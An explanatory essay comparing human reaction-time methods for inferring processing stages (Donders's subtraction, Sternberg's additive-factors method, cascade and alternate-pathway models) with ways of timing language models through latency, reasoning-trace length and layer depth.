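# Inferring processing stages in language models from latency, reasoning length and layer depth

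## What a processing stage is, and what can be timed in a language model

Psychologists have long treated response time as evidence about the steps of people's thinking, from Franciscus Donders's experiments of 1868 to the methods Saul Sternberg published a century later. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also takes longer to respond to some problems than others. To work out how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour, a person might pick out the numbers, decide to multiply the hourly wage by a fraction of an hour, and then calculate the answer, $10. Does a language model go through the same steps in the same order, and could an experimenter find out by timing it?

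### Stages are operations in time

A stage is a distinct operation that occupies its own stretch of time between question and answer. Sternberg (2001) points out in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* that, in the simplest case, evidence for a two-stage model shows only that the process can be divided at some moment, with one operation before it and another after. It doesn't show where in the brain either operation happens, or whether the same tissue performs both.

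Sternberg explains the point with two kinds of drawing. In a flow chart, the boxes are operations and an arrow means "and then"; in a circuit diagram, the boxes are pieces of equipment and an arrow means that a signal passes from one to the other. The two can look identical, and psychologists have confused them. In 1984 Donald Broadbent described stage models as a pipeline carrying information from the senses to the muscles, and took them to rule out any influence of later knowledge on earlier perception. Sternberg's counterexample is a reader faced with a badly printed word. In one stage the reader forms a first interpretation from a sample of the letters' features; in the next, the same process runs again on a fresh sample, guided by the first interpretation. The flow chart has two boxes, but the circuit diagram may need only one, with an arrow from its output back to its input. Max Coltheart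 had argued along Broadbent's lines, and Sternberg (2013) gave him the same reply in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*: a later stage can re-use the equipment that carried out an earlier one, so stage models are compatible with feedback.

Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, argues that stages are actions, not actors. Three stages could be carried out by three processors, by one, or by two if one of them handles two stages. He criticizes Tovey and Herdman's account of how people notice changes in a scene, which places a gate between two stages to send large and small changes down different paths. Kersten objects that a gate is a device with causal powers, whereas a stage model describes only a sequence of operations.

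Sternberg adds two cautions that matter for the word problem. First, one operation may follow another without using anything the earlier one produced. A person who has to recognise two unrelated words, for example, may process them one at a time because capacity is limited. Second, total time cannot distinguish doing all of A and then all of B from alternating between them. Someone who reads a number, does a little arithmetic and reads the next number could take as long as someone who reads everything first. So even if total times pointed to separate reading and calculating operations, they would not show whether all the reading came before any of the calculating.

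### How a language model gets from question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but a German example in the book splits 12 words into 27 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does the same general kind of calculation, using its own learned settings, called weights. The last layer outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again, repeating this until it picks a special token that ends the response. One run through all the layers, which produces one token, is called a forward pass.

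The stack may have 12 layers or 96 or more, according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*. Inside a layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then works on each token's vector separately. Each component reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any layer as the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers below have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so layer 30 can draw directly on the output of layer 5. The layers run in a fixed order, like the stages in Broadbent's pipeline, but each layer's output is available to all later layers, not only the next one.

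This arrangement makes it easy to confuse the flow chart with the circuit diagram. Within a single forward pass, later operations happen higher in the stack of layers. Over several forward passes, a later operation need not be higher up, because every new token goes through the same layers. Suppose the model writes that 50 minutes is 50/60 of an hour, and then that 12 × 50/60 is 10. The same stack has performed both operations, one after the other, so the flow chart has two boxes and the circuit diagram has one, as with the badly printed word.

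Text like this, which a model writes before its answer, is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Users first obtained these traces by putting worked examples in their prompts. Developers now train models, called reasoning models, to write them by default, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training adjusts its weights to make correct responses more likely. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) compares reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with other models, including GPT-4o. It puts Qwen3-32B in both groups because that model can run with or without reasoning.

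A model that gives a one-token answer without a trace has to do all its work by the end of the forward pass that produces the token. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what models can do under that restriction and what a trace adds. They split problems like Weng's, one of their examples, into two separate tasks. In one, the model had only to give the expression, 12 × 50/60, or its equivalent with letters for the numbers. In the other, it received the expression and had only to calculate. Averaged over four models with between 7 and 32 billion weights, allowing a trace raised accuracy by 58.7 percentage points on the calculation and by 6.7 points on the expression with letters. On these problems, then, the trace mainly helps with arithmetic. Because the study measured accuracy, the result is evidence about which operation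 benefits from extra text, but not about how long either operation takes.

### Seconds, tokens and layers

An experimenter has three candidate measures for timing a model. The most obvious is latency, the time between sending a request and receiving the output, and it is the closest counterpart of human reaction time. *AURAL* (2026), a paper on language models for speech, measured latency over 256 examples. The initial processing of the prompt took about 0.05 seconds. A version of the model that reasoned in text then spent 1.1 seconds on its reasoning trace and about 0.017 seconds on each token of its visible answer.

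In the same measurements, the version that reasoned in text took 1.51 seconds to complete a response, and the base model took 1.38. The totals are close, but the base model spent most of its time writing a long answer, while the other version spent it writing a long reasoning trace and then a short answer. Total response time does not reveal this difference, so the experimenter has to choose which interval to time. Even then, the measured time depends on the hardware and how busy it is.

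Reasoning length, the number of tokens in the reasoning trace, does not depend on how fast the hardware is. Each token ordinarily takes one forward pass, so reasoning length counts how many times the model has run its stack before starting on the answer. Token position can also mark time within a single response. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* divides each response into 25 equal bins and counts how many tokens in each bin belong to each category of reasoning. Because every response is divided into 25 bins regardless of its length, the method gives the order of the categories and their relative share, but discards absolute length.

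The remaining measure is depth, the number of layers a forward pass has gone through when some piece of information appears or a prediction settles. Researchers measure it by decoding the residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last. Cheng and colleagues did this with the 32-layer Llama-3 8B as it answered simple word problems without a reasoning trace. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the operation (such as plus or minus) appeared around layers 13 and 14. The numbers arrived at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18. When the researchers copied internal states from one problem into another, layer by layer, the effects on the answer pointed to the same sequence.

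For this model and these problems, that answers the opening question fairly directly. The order is operation, then numbers, then calculation, which is a little surprising. The second stage is the arrival of the numbers at the last token. Lower layers had already processed the numbers at their own positions in the text, so the finding does not mean that the model chose an operation before reading them. The evidence came from inside the model, without measuring time, and the problems had only one or two steps.

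Layer depth may still be related to human reading time. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) measured how surprising each word of a text was at each layer of a model, and computed the average depth at which that value changed. Across ten models and eight collections of English reading times, people read a word more slowly when this change happened in later layers than when it happened earlier for an equally surprising word. Including depth improved predictions of reading time only slightly, about a third as much as a standard measure of the model's uncertainty does, and the improvement varied considerably between collections.

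The models themselves did not slow down on those words. An ordinary forward pass runs through every layer whether the prediction settles at the tenth or the thirtieth, so the depth at which it settles is a position in a sequence of operations and doesn't affect how long the pass takes. A subtraction or an additivity test on layers would therefore need a different justification from the one used for reaction times.

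### Why infer stages from outside

Timing is useful when researchers can't decode a model's layers. They can decode the layers of Llama-3 because it is an open-weight model, which means that its developer has released the weights and anyone can run and inspect it. Many of the leading systems are closed, so the developer keeps the weights and outsiders can only send in text and get text back. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares this with psychology before modern neuroscience, when psychologists had to work out the organisation of the mind from behaviour.

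Reaction time was one of their main tools. In a well-known example that Ku and colleagues cite, people respond faster to the statement that a canary can sing than to the statement that a canary can fly. The proposed explanation is that memory links singing to canaries but flying to birds, so the second statement takes an extra step. The experimenters didn't have to ask participants how their memories worked, which participants could hardly have explained. People also tend to answer such questions with what they think the experimenter wants or society approves of.

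Language models have a version of this last problem. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 gave a cautious reply and advised against stereotypes. But when asked to match words with the names Julia and Ben, it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "management" and "salary" to Ben. The matching task adapts a psychological test that relies on reaction times in people, but the version for models recorded choices instead. The result is good evidence that indirect methods can carry over to language models, but it doesn't test the timing part of the method.

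Even a complete reasoning trace would not establish a model's processing stages, because the trace is more output from the model and may not show the computation that produced the answer. The single-pass experiments give a reason for doubt, because a model that can set up and solve a simple problem without writing anything can presumably do some of its work unwritten when it does write. Several companies also show users only a summary of the trace.

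These restrictions affect the three measures differently. Measuring layer depth requires access to a model's internals, so only the developers of a closed model can do it. Any user can measure latency, and usually reasoning length too, since companies that hide a reasoning trace commonly still report how many tokens it contained and charge for them. With an open-weight model, a researcher can infer stages from latency or token counts and then check the inference by looking inside the same model, which Donders had no way to do with his subjects.

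## Human reaction-time experiments: the subtraction and additive-factors methods

In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (The Speed of Mental Processes, 1868), Donders listed twelve events between a stimulus and a response, from the first effect on the sense organ to the movement of the muscle. He could time only the whole series. He worked out from the speed of nerve impulses that the mental part took less than a tenth of a second, but admitted he couldn't show that it took any time at all.

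His solution was to add a mental operation to the task and measure how much longer the response took. Physiologists already studied nerves in a similar way. Hermann von Helmholtz had stimulated a frog's nerve at two distances from the muscle and calculated the speed of the impulse from the difference between the two times, which cancelled out the time the muscle itself needed. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a draft textbook chapter, compares this with timing a runner at 90 metres and again at 100. If the times are 9.2 and 10 seconds, the runner covered the last 10 metres in 0.8 seconds, however slow the start was.

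### Donders's three tasks

Donders and a colleague spoke into a phonautograph, a device that traced sound vibrations onto a turning cylinder. One called out a vowel and the other repeated it as fast as he could. A tuning fork traced 261 vibrations per second on the same cylinder, so Donders could measure the delay between the two voices by counting the fork's vibrations. He used this method to compare three tasks.

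| Task | What the speaker did | Mean time (ms) | Minimum time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Repeated a vowel he knew in advance | 201 | 170.5 |
| Go/no-go | Repeated one particular vowel and ignored the others | 237 | 212.6 |
| Choice | Repeated whichever vowel he heard | 284 | 237.5 |

Donders reasoned that the go/no-go task adds only vowel recognition to the simple task, because the speaker's mouth is already in position for the only sound he might have to make. The choice task also requires the speaker to choose what to say. Subtracting the mean times therefore gives 237 − 201 = 36 milliseconds for recognising the vowel and 284 − 237 = 47 milliseconds for choosing the response.

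The minimum times instead give 42 milliseconds for recognising and 25 for choosing. Donders valued them because distractions lengthen a response, so the fastest responses should be the least disturbed. He averaged these estimates with those from the mean times and reported about 39 milliseconds for recognising and 36 for choosing. The averages are nearly equal only because choosing took longer on the means and recognising took longer on the minimums.

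The times also all came from Donders himself, in three series on a single evening. Other people found the go/no-go task hard and spoke when they should have kept silent. Donders thought one such mistake spoiled a whole series, because someone who had answered too early once might not have waited to recognise the vowel on the other trials.

### What a subtraction takes for granted

Interpreting 36 milliseconds as the duration of an operation requires three hypotheses, which Sternberg sets out in his 2001 paper. The first is a theory of each task, meaning a list of its operations. The simple task might consist of hearing and speaking, and the go/no-go task of hearing, recognising and speaking. The second is pure insertion, which means that adding recognising doesn't change how long hearing and speaking take. The third is summation, which means that the durations of the operations add up to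 the reaction time, as they would if each operation started when the one before it finished.

Any two times have a difference, so subtracting them doesn't test any of these assumptions. The difference is the duration of the extra operation only if the rest of the task stays the same. Pachella (1973) writes in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research* that the comparison task must contain every process in the experimental task except the one the researcher wants to isolate. He adds that researchers often use the method without naming it.

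Donders had noticed the same weakness in Helmholtz's experiments on people. Helmholtz stimulated the skin at one point near the brain and at another farther away, asked for the same hand movement each time, and attributed the whole difference in reaction time to the extra length of nerve. Donders doubted that the brain took equally long in both cases, since the two signals reached it by different routes and it might process them differently.

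From the 1890s, Oswald Külpe and his school in Germany objected to Donders's subtraction method, which assumes that new instructions can add an operation and leave the rest of the process unchanged. They argued that people prepare differently for a different task and attend to different things, so the whole process changes.

One of Donders's own results points to a problem with the subtraction method. His choice task took about 170 milliseconds longer than his simple task for written vowels, but only about 85 milliseconds longer for spoken ones. In the go/no-go task, however, he recognised a written vowel almost as quickly as a spoken one. He explained that in the choice task he had to be ready for any letter, whereas in the go/no-go task he could picture the one letter that mattered and check whether the new one matched it. If he was right, recognising a letter was a different operation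 in the two tasks, so subtracting the go/no-go time from the choice time doesn't isolate the time taken to choose a response.

*Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* reports that in some later studies people were faster, on average, in the choice task than in the go/no-go task. Subtraction would then give a negative time for choosing a response. The chapter attributes this to differences in practice, because people become experts at almost any task they repeat, and times from two tasks are comparable only if people are equally expert at both. Practice may well explain the result, and experimenters can correct for it. But equal practice wouldn't answer Külpe's objection, because two equally familiar tasks can still involve different operations. For example, the go/no-go task requires people to decide whether to respond, and the simple task doesn't.

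### Testing pure insertion

According to Sanders, in *Reaction Processes*, psychologists realised only in the late 1960s that nobody had put Donders's hypothesis to a serious experimental test. One way to do so requires four tasks. Suppose that Task 0 consists of operations A and D. Task 1 adds B, Task 2 adds C instead, and Task 3 adds both. If pure insertion and summation hold, B should add the same amount of time whether or not C is present:

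RT3 − RT2 = RT1 − RT0

Taylor recognised this prediction and tested it in 1966. If Tasks 0 to 3 took 300, 360, 400 and 460 milliseconds, B would add 60 milliseconds both with and without C, as predicted. If Task 3 took 500 milliseconds instead, B would add 60 without C and 100 with it, and at least one of the hypotheses would be wrong.

Even a successful test would not prove that the insertion is pure. Suppose that inserting B also slows A by 20 milliseconds, with or without C. Both differences then include the extra 20 milliseconds, so the equation still holds, but the estimate for B is 20 milliseconds too high.

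A series of ever longer tasks can't test pure insertion at all. In 1995 Michael Posner and Marcus Raichle proposed a test of this kind for brain scans, in which researchers subtract levels of activity instead of times. The series leaves out Task 2, so that Task 0 contains A and D, Task 1 contains A, B and D, and Task 3 contains all four. Put in terms of reaction times, the prediction is that one large step adds as much as two smaller ones:

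RT3 − RT0 = (RT1 − RT0) + (RT3 − RT1)

As Sternberg points out, this is an algebraic identity. RT1 is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and any three numbers satisfy the equation. For example, with times of 300, 900 and 460 milliseconds, the left side is 160 and the right side is 600 − 440, also 160, even though Task 1 took almost twice as long as the task that supposedly contains it. Taylor's test can fail because it includes a fourth time, from Task 2, which the other three don't determine.

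Sternberg describes another check, which uses only two tasks and varies a factor within both. Suppose an experimenter makes the spoken response harder to pronounce. If speaking is the same operation in Donders's simple and go/no-go tasks, both reaction times should increase by the same amount. A change that affects only the inserted operation should increase the reaction time only in the longer task.

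### The additive-factors method

Sternberg extended this idea in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), which introduced the additive-factors method. The experimenter uses one task and varies two factors, each expected to change the speed of a different operation. In a digit-naming task, for example, the factors might be how clearly the digit is printed and how familiar the required response is. The requirement that each factor affect only one of the operations is called selective influence.

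Selective influence is easiest to check with pure measures, which each reflect only one operation. Sternberg's simplest example is an experiment by Seth Roberts (1981) with rats that pressed a lever for food. Food became available a fixed time after a light or sound came on. On trials without food, the rats pressed faster and faster until about the time food was usually due, then slowed down. When Roberts increased the usual delay from 20 to 40 seconds, the peak came 20 seconds later, but the peak rate of pressing hardly changed. When he raised the share of trials with food from 20 to 80 per cent, the peak rate rose by 42 presses a minute, but the peak came only about a second later. The time of the peak seems to be a pure measure of the rat's internal clock, and the peak rate a pure measure of whatever controls how fast the rat presses.

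Reaction time is a composite measure, because all the operations contribute to a single number. To look for separate operations in it, an experimenter also needs a combination rule, and for stages the rule is summation. Call the factors F and G, and let u and v be the mean durations of two stages. If F affects only u and G affects only v, the mean reaction time is

RT(F, G) = u(F) + v(G)

Now change F from level 1 to level 2 and keep G at some level k. The reaction time changes by

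[u(F2) + v(Gk)] − [u(F1) + v(Gk)] = u(F2) − u(F1)

The term v(Gk) cancels, so the effect of F is the same at every level of G. Likewise, the effect of G is the same at every level of F, and changing both factors adds the two effects.

The durations of the two stages don't have to be independent for this to work, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. This holds even if drowsiness slows both operations on some trials. If the durations are independent, the factors should also have additive effects on the variance of the reaction times. A multiplicative rule needs an extra assumption, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means only if the two quantities are uncorrelated.

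Here are some invented times, in milliseconds, for the digit-naming task:

| Additive | Familiar response | Unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 | 480 |
| Degraded digit | 450 | 530 |
| Effect of degrading | 50 | 50 |

Degrading the digit costs 50 milliseconds whichever response the person has to give. This is what would happen if one stage identified the digit, another selected the response, and each factor affected only one of them. Now change one number:

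| Interacting | Familiar response | Unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 | 480 |
| Degraded digit | 450 | 600 |
| Effect of degrading | 50 | 120 |

The effect of degrading now depends on the response, and the 70-millisecond difference is the interaction. If the process consists of stages, the two factors must affect at least one stage in common.

An additive result jointly supports the hypotheses that there are two separate operations, that each factor influences only one of them, and that their durations add up. An interaction shows that at least one of these hypotheses is wrong, but not which one. For example, there may still be two separate stages, with one factor affecting both. Additive effects don't prove that there are separate stages, since some models in which operations overlap in time can also produce additive or nearly additive effects.

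The additive-factors method doesn't need pure insertion, because it doesn't insert a stage. But people must carry out the same operations in every condition, and giving them the same instructions doesn't guarantee that. Sternberg gives the example of recalling a list of words in any order. Many psychologists believe that people start with the words still in short-term memory and then switch to searching long-term memory, even though the instructions stay the same. Sternberg recommends using more than two levels of each factor where possible, because a factor that affects the same operations throughout its range should show the same pattern of effects at each step.

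Additivity means finding no interaction, and an imprecise experiment can easily miss one. Sternberg wants researchers to report how precisely they measured the interaction, so that readers can tell how large an interaction the experiment might have missed. He also suggests borrowing a test from drug research, where researchers show that two drugs are equivalent by demonstrating that any difference between them lies within a range defined as negligible. Researchers could use the same test to show that any interaction is negligibly small.

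Whether effects are additive also depends on the scale. Suppose that degrading a digit doubles the reaction time, from 400 to 800 milliseconds for a familiar response and from 600 to 1,200 for an unfamiliar one. The factors interact in milliseconds, because the increase is 400 in one case and 600 in the other, but on a logarithmic scale the two increases are equal. Pachella argues that this is a serious problem for scores such as percentage correct, which often stand in for something such as how much a person has learned, because another scale might serve just as well and make the interaction disappear. Researchers have a good reason to add up milliseconds rather than their logarithms, since mental events take real time. That reason may not apply to adding up reasoning tokens.

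### Scanning a memorised list

*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) had already used reaction times to study how people check whether an item is in a short list they have just memorised. Eight students each saw a series of one to six digits, with each digit shown for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if it had been in the series and another if it hadn't, and then tried to recall the series in order.

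Each extra digit in the series added about 38 milliseconds to the mean reaction time. A straight line through the means accounted for 99.4 per cent of their variance and had an intercept of 397 milliseconds. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one by one. If so, the slope is the time for one comparison, and the intercept is the time for everything else, such as perceiving the test digit and pulling the lever.

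This is still subtraction, but a safer form than Donders's, because the task is the same for every list length and the extra operation is another of a kind the task already contains. The straight line is also a partial check, because it shows that a further comparison takes about as long in a long list as in a short one.

For lists of two to six digits, the lines for the students' "yes" and "no" responses had almost the same slope. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, they would need only (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average for a list of s digits, and the "yes" line would be half as steep as the "no" line. Sternberg inferred that people go through the whole list even after they have found the digit. This may be quicker if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan, because people then check once at the end instead of after every comparison. The scan runs at 25 to 30 digits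 a second, about four times as fast as people can say digits silently to themselves, so it is probably not the silent rehearsal that the students reported.

Sternberg also considered whether people make all the comparisons at the same time and respond when the slowest one finishes. Reaction time would still increase with the length of the list, because the slowest comparison is likely to take longer when there are more of them. He calculated the largest increase that independent, simultaneous comparisons could produce, and the observed increase was greater. This rules out independent parallel comparisons, but not parallel comparisons that affect one another's speed.

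In a second experiment, six other students used the same set of one, two or four digits for a whole block of trials and didn't have to recall it. The slope was again 38 milliseconds, but this doesn't show that recall makes no difference, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. *Effect of a simple experimental control* (2023) compared people who had to recall the digits with people who didn't. Those who had to recall them were consistently slower, and the curve for their "yes" responses had a different shape. Their results were also related to their memory span, while the other group's were not. This is good evidence for Külpe's view, because having to recall the list seems to have changed how people did the rest of the task.

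The additive-factors method can also be applied to the scanning task. Posner (2005), in *Timing the Brain*, describes how Sternberg divided the task into three stages. The clarity of the test digit affects a sensory stage, the number of items in memory affects a comparison stage, and the difficulty of the response affects a response stage. Factors that affect different stages should have additive effects on reaction time.

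Later researchers looked for a further stage before the comparison. Schweickert, Fortin and colleagues (2014), in *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing and working*, describe an experiment by Wickens and colleagues in which people memorised a list of two or four items. The test item came either immediately or after they had counted backwards in threes for a while, by which point they had to retrieve the list from long-term memory. The counting and the longer list each slowed responses, and the two effects were additive, as they would be if people first retrieve the list and then search it.

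Schweickert and colleagues also found additive effects on reaction time, but multiplicative effects on the percentage of correct answers. The same two stages explain both results, since their times add when one follows the other and their success rates multiply when both must succeed. If people retrieve the list correctly 90 per cent of the time and search it correctly 80 per cent of the time, they should answer correctly about 72 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore use accuracy as a composite measure too, as long as they use the right combination rule.

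### Comparing numbers

In 1996 Stanislas Dehaene applied the additive-factors method to a task in which people decide whether a number is greater or less than five. Posner describes the four stages that Dehaene proposed and the factor he matched to each:

| Proposed stage | Factor |
|---|---|
| Identifying the number | A digit or a written word, such as "3" or "three" |
| Comparing it with five | Close to five, such as six, or far from it, such as nine |
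| Selecting the response | Dominant or non-dominant hand |
| Checking for errors | Correct or incorrect trials |

The effects were additive. Reading a word instead of a digit, for example, added about the same time whether the number was close to five or far from it. Dehaene also recorded electrical activity at the scalp, and each factor affected it at a different time and with a different distribution across the head. The evidence for the last stage is weaker because Dehaene could control which numbers people saw and which hand they used, but not when they made mistakes. People may have been less attentive on those trials from the start.

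Brain recordings can provide an even more direct check when a signal marks the boundary between two stages. Sternberg describes a study by Smulders and colleagues (1995) in which 14 people saw a digit and pressed keys with the left or right hand. Shortly before a person moves one hand, the side of the brain that controls it becomes more active than the other side. The mean reaction time was 416 milliseconds, with 264 milliseconds before this difference began and 152 after.

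Degrading the digit lengthened the early part by 34 milliseconds and the late part by only 1. Requiring three keystrokes instead of one lengthened the late part by 21 milliseconds and the early part by 4, which was within the margin of error. The two parts were therefore good candidates for pure measures. Total reaction time led to the same conclusion even without the brain recordings. Degrading the digit increased it by 35 milliseconds and requiring three keystrokes increased it by 25, with an interaction of only 2 milliseconds (standard error 5).

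### Two answers about sleep

The additive-factors method and a comparison of tasks led to opposite conclusions in a sleep-deprivation study by Sanders and colleagues (1982), which Sternberg also describes. Sixteen people saw the digits 2 to 5 as patterns of dots, either intact or degraded by extra dots, and had to say a number as quickly as possible. In the easy condition they named the digit, and in the hard condition they said "three" for 2, "four" for 3, "five" for 4 and "two" for 5. They were tested in the morning and afternoon, both after a normal night's sleep and after a night awake in the laboratory.

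Sleep deprivation added 17 milliseconds to reaction times when the digits were intact and 98 when they were degraded, but it barely changed the extra time people needed for the unfamiliar responses. Degrading the digits and changing the responses also had additive effects. If lack of sleep slowed all thinking, it should have made both kinds of difficulty worse. These results instead suggest that people first identify the digit and then select a response, and that lack of sleep slows only the first stage.

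Time of day interacted with both sleep and the quality of the digits, but not with the familiarity of the responses, so it also seems to affect identification.

The experiment had only two levels of each factor, so Sternberg couldn't tell whether a small departure from additivity was systematic. People also failed to respond on about 11 per cent of trials. When he analysed how often they responded instead of how fast, the results for sleep were much the same, but the quality of the digits and the familiarity of the responses appeared to interact slightly. These weaknesses cast less doubt on the large difference between 17 and 98 milliseconds than on the evidence that the other effects were exactly additive.

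Researchers who compared performance across many tasks had reached the opposite conclusion. Lack of sleep made people worse at so many tasks that Dinges and Kribbs (1991) wrote of "a generalized effect of sleepiness on all cognitive functioning." Sternberg explains the conflict by suggesting that every task may require perception. If so, lack of sleep could affect only perception and still make people worse at every task, and a researcher who compares whole tasks might mistake this for a general decline. Humphrey, Kramer and Stanny (1994) used the peak of a brain wave, the P300, to divide reaction time into an early and a late part, and their results also suggested that the effect is on perception.

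## Mathematical models and simulations: when additive effects do not mean stages

Psychologists have built several models in which factors have additive effects on mean time, exactly or very nearly, even though no operation has to wait for another to finish. Additive effects alone therefore don't show that a process has stages.

### Processes in cascade

In a stage model of digit naming, a person finishes identifying the digit before starting to select a response. James McClelland dropped this restriction in *On the Time Relations of Mental Processes* (1979). In his cascade model, all the processes run continuously, and each passes on its output as it becomes available.

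Suppose one process detects lines and curves, another identifies digits and a third activates spoken names. Each has an activation, a, which moves towards its current input at a speed of k × (input − a), so a process with a higher rate k catches up with its input faster. The person responds when the last process's activation reaches a criterion, c, set as a fraction of its final value.

Call the lowest of the three rates k3. Once the two faster processes have nearly caught up, the output, as a share of its final value, is approximately

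1 − [k1/(k1 − k3)] × [k2/(k2 − k3)] × e^(−k3·t)

Setting this equal to c and solving for t gives the reaction time:

t ≈ (1/k3) × [ln(k1/(k1 − k3)) + ln(k2/(k2 − k3)) + ln(1/(1 − c))]

The logarithm turns a product into a sum, with the rate k1 in one term and k2 in another, so a factor that changes only k1 adds the same amount of time whatever the value of k2. The times below are in milliseconds and do not use the approximation. The slowest process has a rate of 0.01 per millisecond, and the criterion is 90 per cent. One factor halves k1 from 0.05 to 0.025, and the other halves k2 from 0.04 to 0.02.

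| | k2 high | k2 low |
|---|---|---|
| k1 high | 281 | 319 |
| k1 low | 309 | 346 |
| Effect of lowering k1 | 28 | 27 |

No ordinary experiment could detect a one-millisecond interaction. A researcher would infer two stages, although all three processes were active from the start.

Two factors that change the same rate do interact. If each of them cuts k1 by a third, the first adds about 13 milliseconds and the second adds another 23. So McClelland's model and a stage model usually lead to the same conclusion about which factors affect the same process. A factor that changes the slowest rate, k3, is the exception. It interacts with the others even though they affect different processes, because k3 appears in every term.

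McClelland's equations describe how activation grows, but reaction times also vary from trial to trial. Ashby (1982), in *Deriving exact predictions from the cascade model*, worked out what the model predicts for reaction times. According to Sternberg, this version can produce nearly additive effects on both the mean and the variance.

Larger cascades may be additive only over a limited range. Robidoux and Besner (2017), in *Reading Aloud*, tested a computer model of reading in which activation flows from the features of letters to whole words and their sounds. They weakened the input to imitate faint print and compared common words with rare ones. The effects of faint print and word frequency were additive when the input was at 80 or 60 per cent of normal. At 40 per cent, faint print delayed rare words by 0.25 processing cycles more than common words, and at 20 per cent by 0.71 more. The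 pattern was almost the same when activation could also flow backwards.

People also show both patterns, but under different conditions. In an experiment by O'Malley and Besner, faint print slowed responses by 106 milliseconds for common words and 121 for rare words when the list contained only words. When the list also included invented words, the delays were 108 and 111 milliseconds. The model can reproduce the second result only if faint print has a weaker effect, but faint print slowed people by about the same amount in both lists. Robidoux and Besner suggest that invented words lead readers to switch from a cascade to a process with at least one discrete stage. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on the failure of one model, and another cascade model might reproduce both results.

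Besner, Wartak and Robidoux (2008) found a similar problem with a different model of word recognition, which David Plaut and James Booth had said could produce additive effects. The effects of print quality and word frequency were additive only when the loss of print quality was moderate. A smaller loss slowed rare words less than common ones, and a larger loss slowed rare words more than common ones. An experiment with only two levels of print quality could have found additive effects by chance, which is a good reason to follow Sternberg's advice and use several levels.

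### Overlapping processes and alternate pathways

Overlapping processes can produce additive effects even without McClelland's particular equations. Suppose that a person can start selecting a response when identification of the digit is half complete, and that selection then takes another 150 milliseconds. If identification takes 200 milliseconds, the reaction time is 100 + 150 = 250 milliseconds. If degrading the digit lengthens identification to 240 milliseconds, the reaction time becomes 120 + 150 = 270. With a harder response that takes 180 milliseconds to select, the two reaction times are 280 and 300. Degrading the digit adds 20 milliseconds to the reaction time in both cases, although the two processes overlap. That is only half of the 40 milliseconds it adds to identification.

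The effects are no longer additive if selection becomes very quick. Suppose selection takes only 80 milliseconds and the response has to wait until identification is complete. The reaction times are then 200 and 240 milliseconds, and the effect of degrading the digit doubles to 40 milliseconds.

Miller, van der Ham and Sanders (1995), in *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity*, showed that many models with overlapping processes produce additive or nearly additive effects on mean times. In some of them, a process passes on its output only above a threshold or in separate chunks; in others, activation grows nonlinearly. A few also produce nearly additive effects on variance. But Miller (1993) found that another family of overlapping models generally did not produce additive effects. Whether overlap can be detected from mean times therefore depends on the details of the model.

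The alternate-pathways model doesn't even use both processes on the same trial. Suppose that a person has to respond to an event that produces a flash and a sound, and responds to the flash on half the trials and to the sound on the other half. Dimming the flash slows only the visual pathway, and lowering the volume slows only the auditory one. If p is the probability of using the visual pathway, the mean reaction time is

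RT(F, G) = p × u(F) + (1 − p) × v(G)

where u and v are the mean times of the two pathways. This is a sum of two terms with one factor in each, just as in a stage model, so the effects on the mean are exactly additive.

### Variances and whole distributions

Seth Roberts and Sternberg compared these rival models in *The Meaning of Additive Reaction-Time Effects: Tests of Three Alternatives* (1993). As a simplified example of their approach, suppose each pathway takes exactly 400 milliseconds with a strong signal and 500 with a weak one. In the stage model, the person processes the flash and then the sound, and each stage takes 200 milliseconds with a strong signal and 250 with a weak one.

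| Condition | Alternate pathways (ms) | Stages (ms) | Mean in both models (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and loud | Always 400 | Always 400 | 400 |
| Dim and loud | Half 400, half 500 | Always 450 | 450 |
| Bright and quiet | Half 400, half 500 | Always 450 | 450 |
| Dim and quiet | Always 500 | Always 500 | 500 |

The means are identical, but the variances differ. In the alternate-pathways model, weakening either signal alone raises the variance from 0 to 2,500, because the two pathways then take different times. Weakening both brings it back to 0, whereas additive effects would have raised it to 5,000. In a stage model with independent durations, the effects are additive for the variance as well as the mean.

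Roberts and Sternberg also used tests that compare whole distributions. In the summation test, the researcher adds each time from the bright-and-loud condition to each time from the dim-and-quiet condition, then does the same with the other two conditions. If the stages are independent, both sets of sums should have the same distribution, because each sum contains one duration of each stage at each level. In the table, the stage model passes, since 400 + 500 and 450 + 450 are both 900. The alternate-pathways model fails because the second set also contains sums of 800 and 1,000.

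The mixture test pools the times instead of adding them. Under the alternate-pathways model, pooling the bright-and-loud times with the dim-and-quiet ones should give the same distribution as pooling the other two conditions. In the table, both of that model's pools are half 400s and half 500s. The stage model fails because one of its pools contains only 450s.

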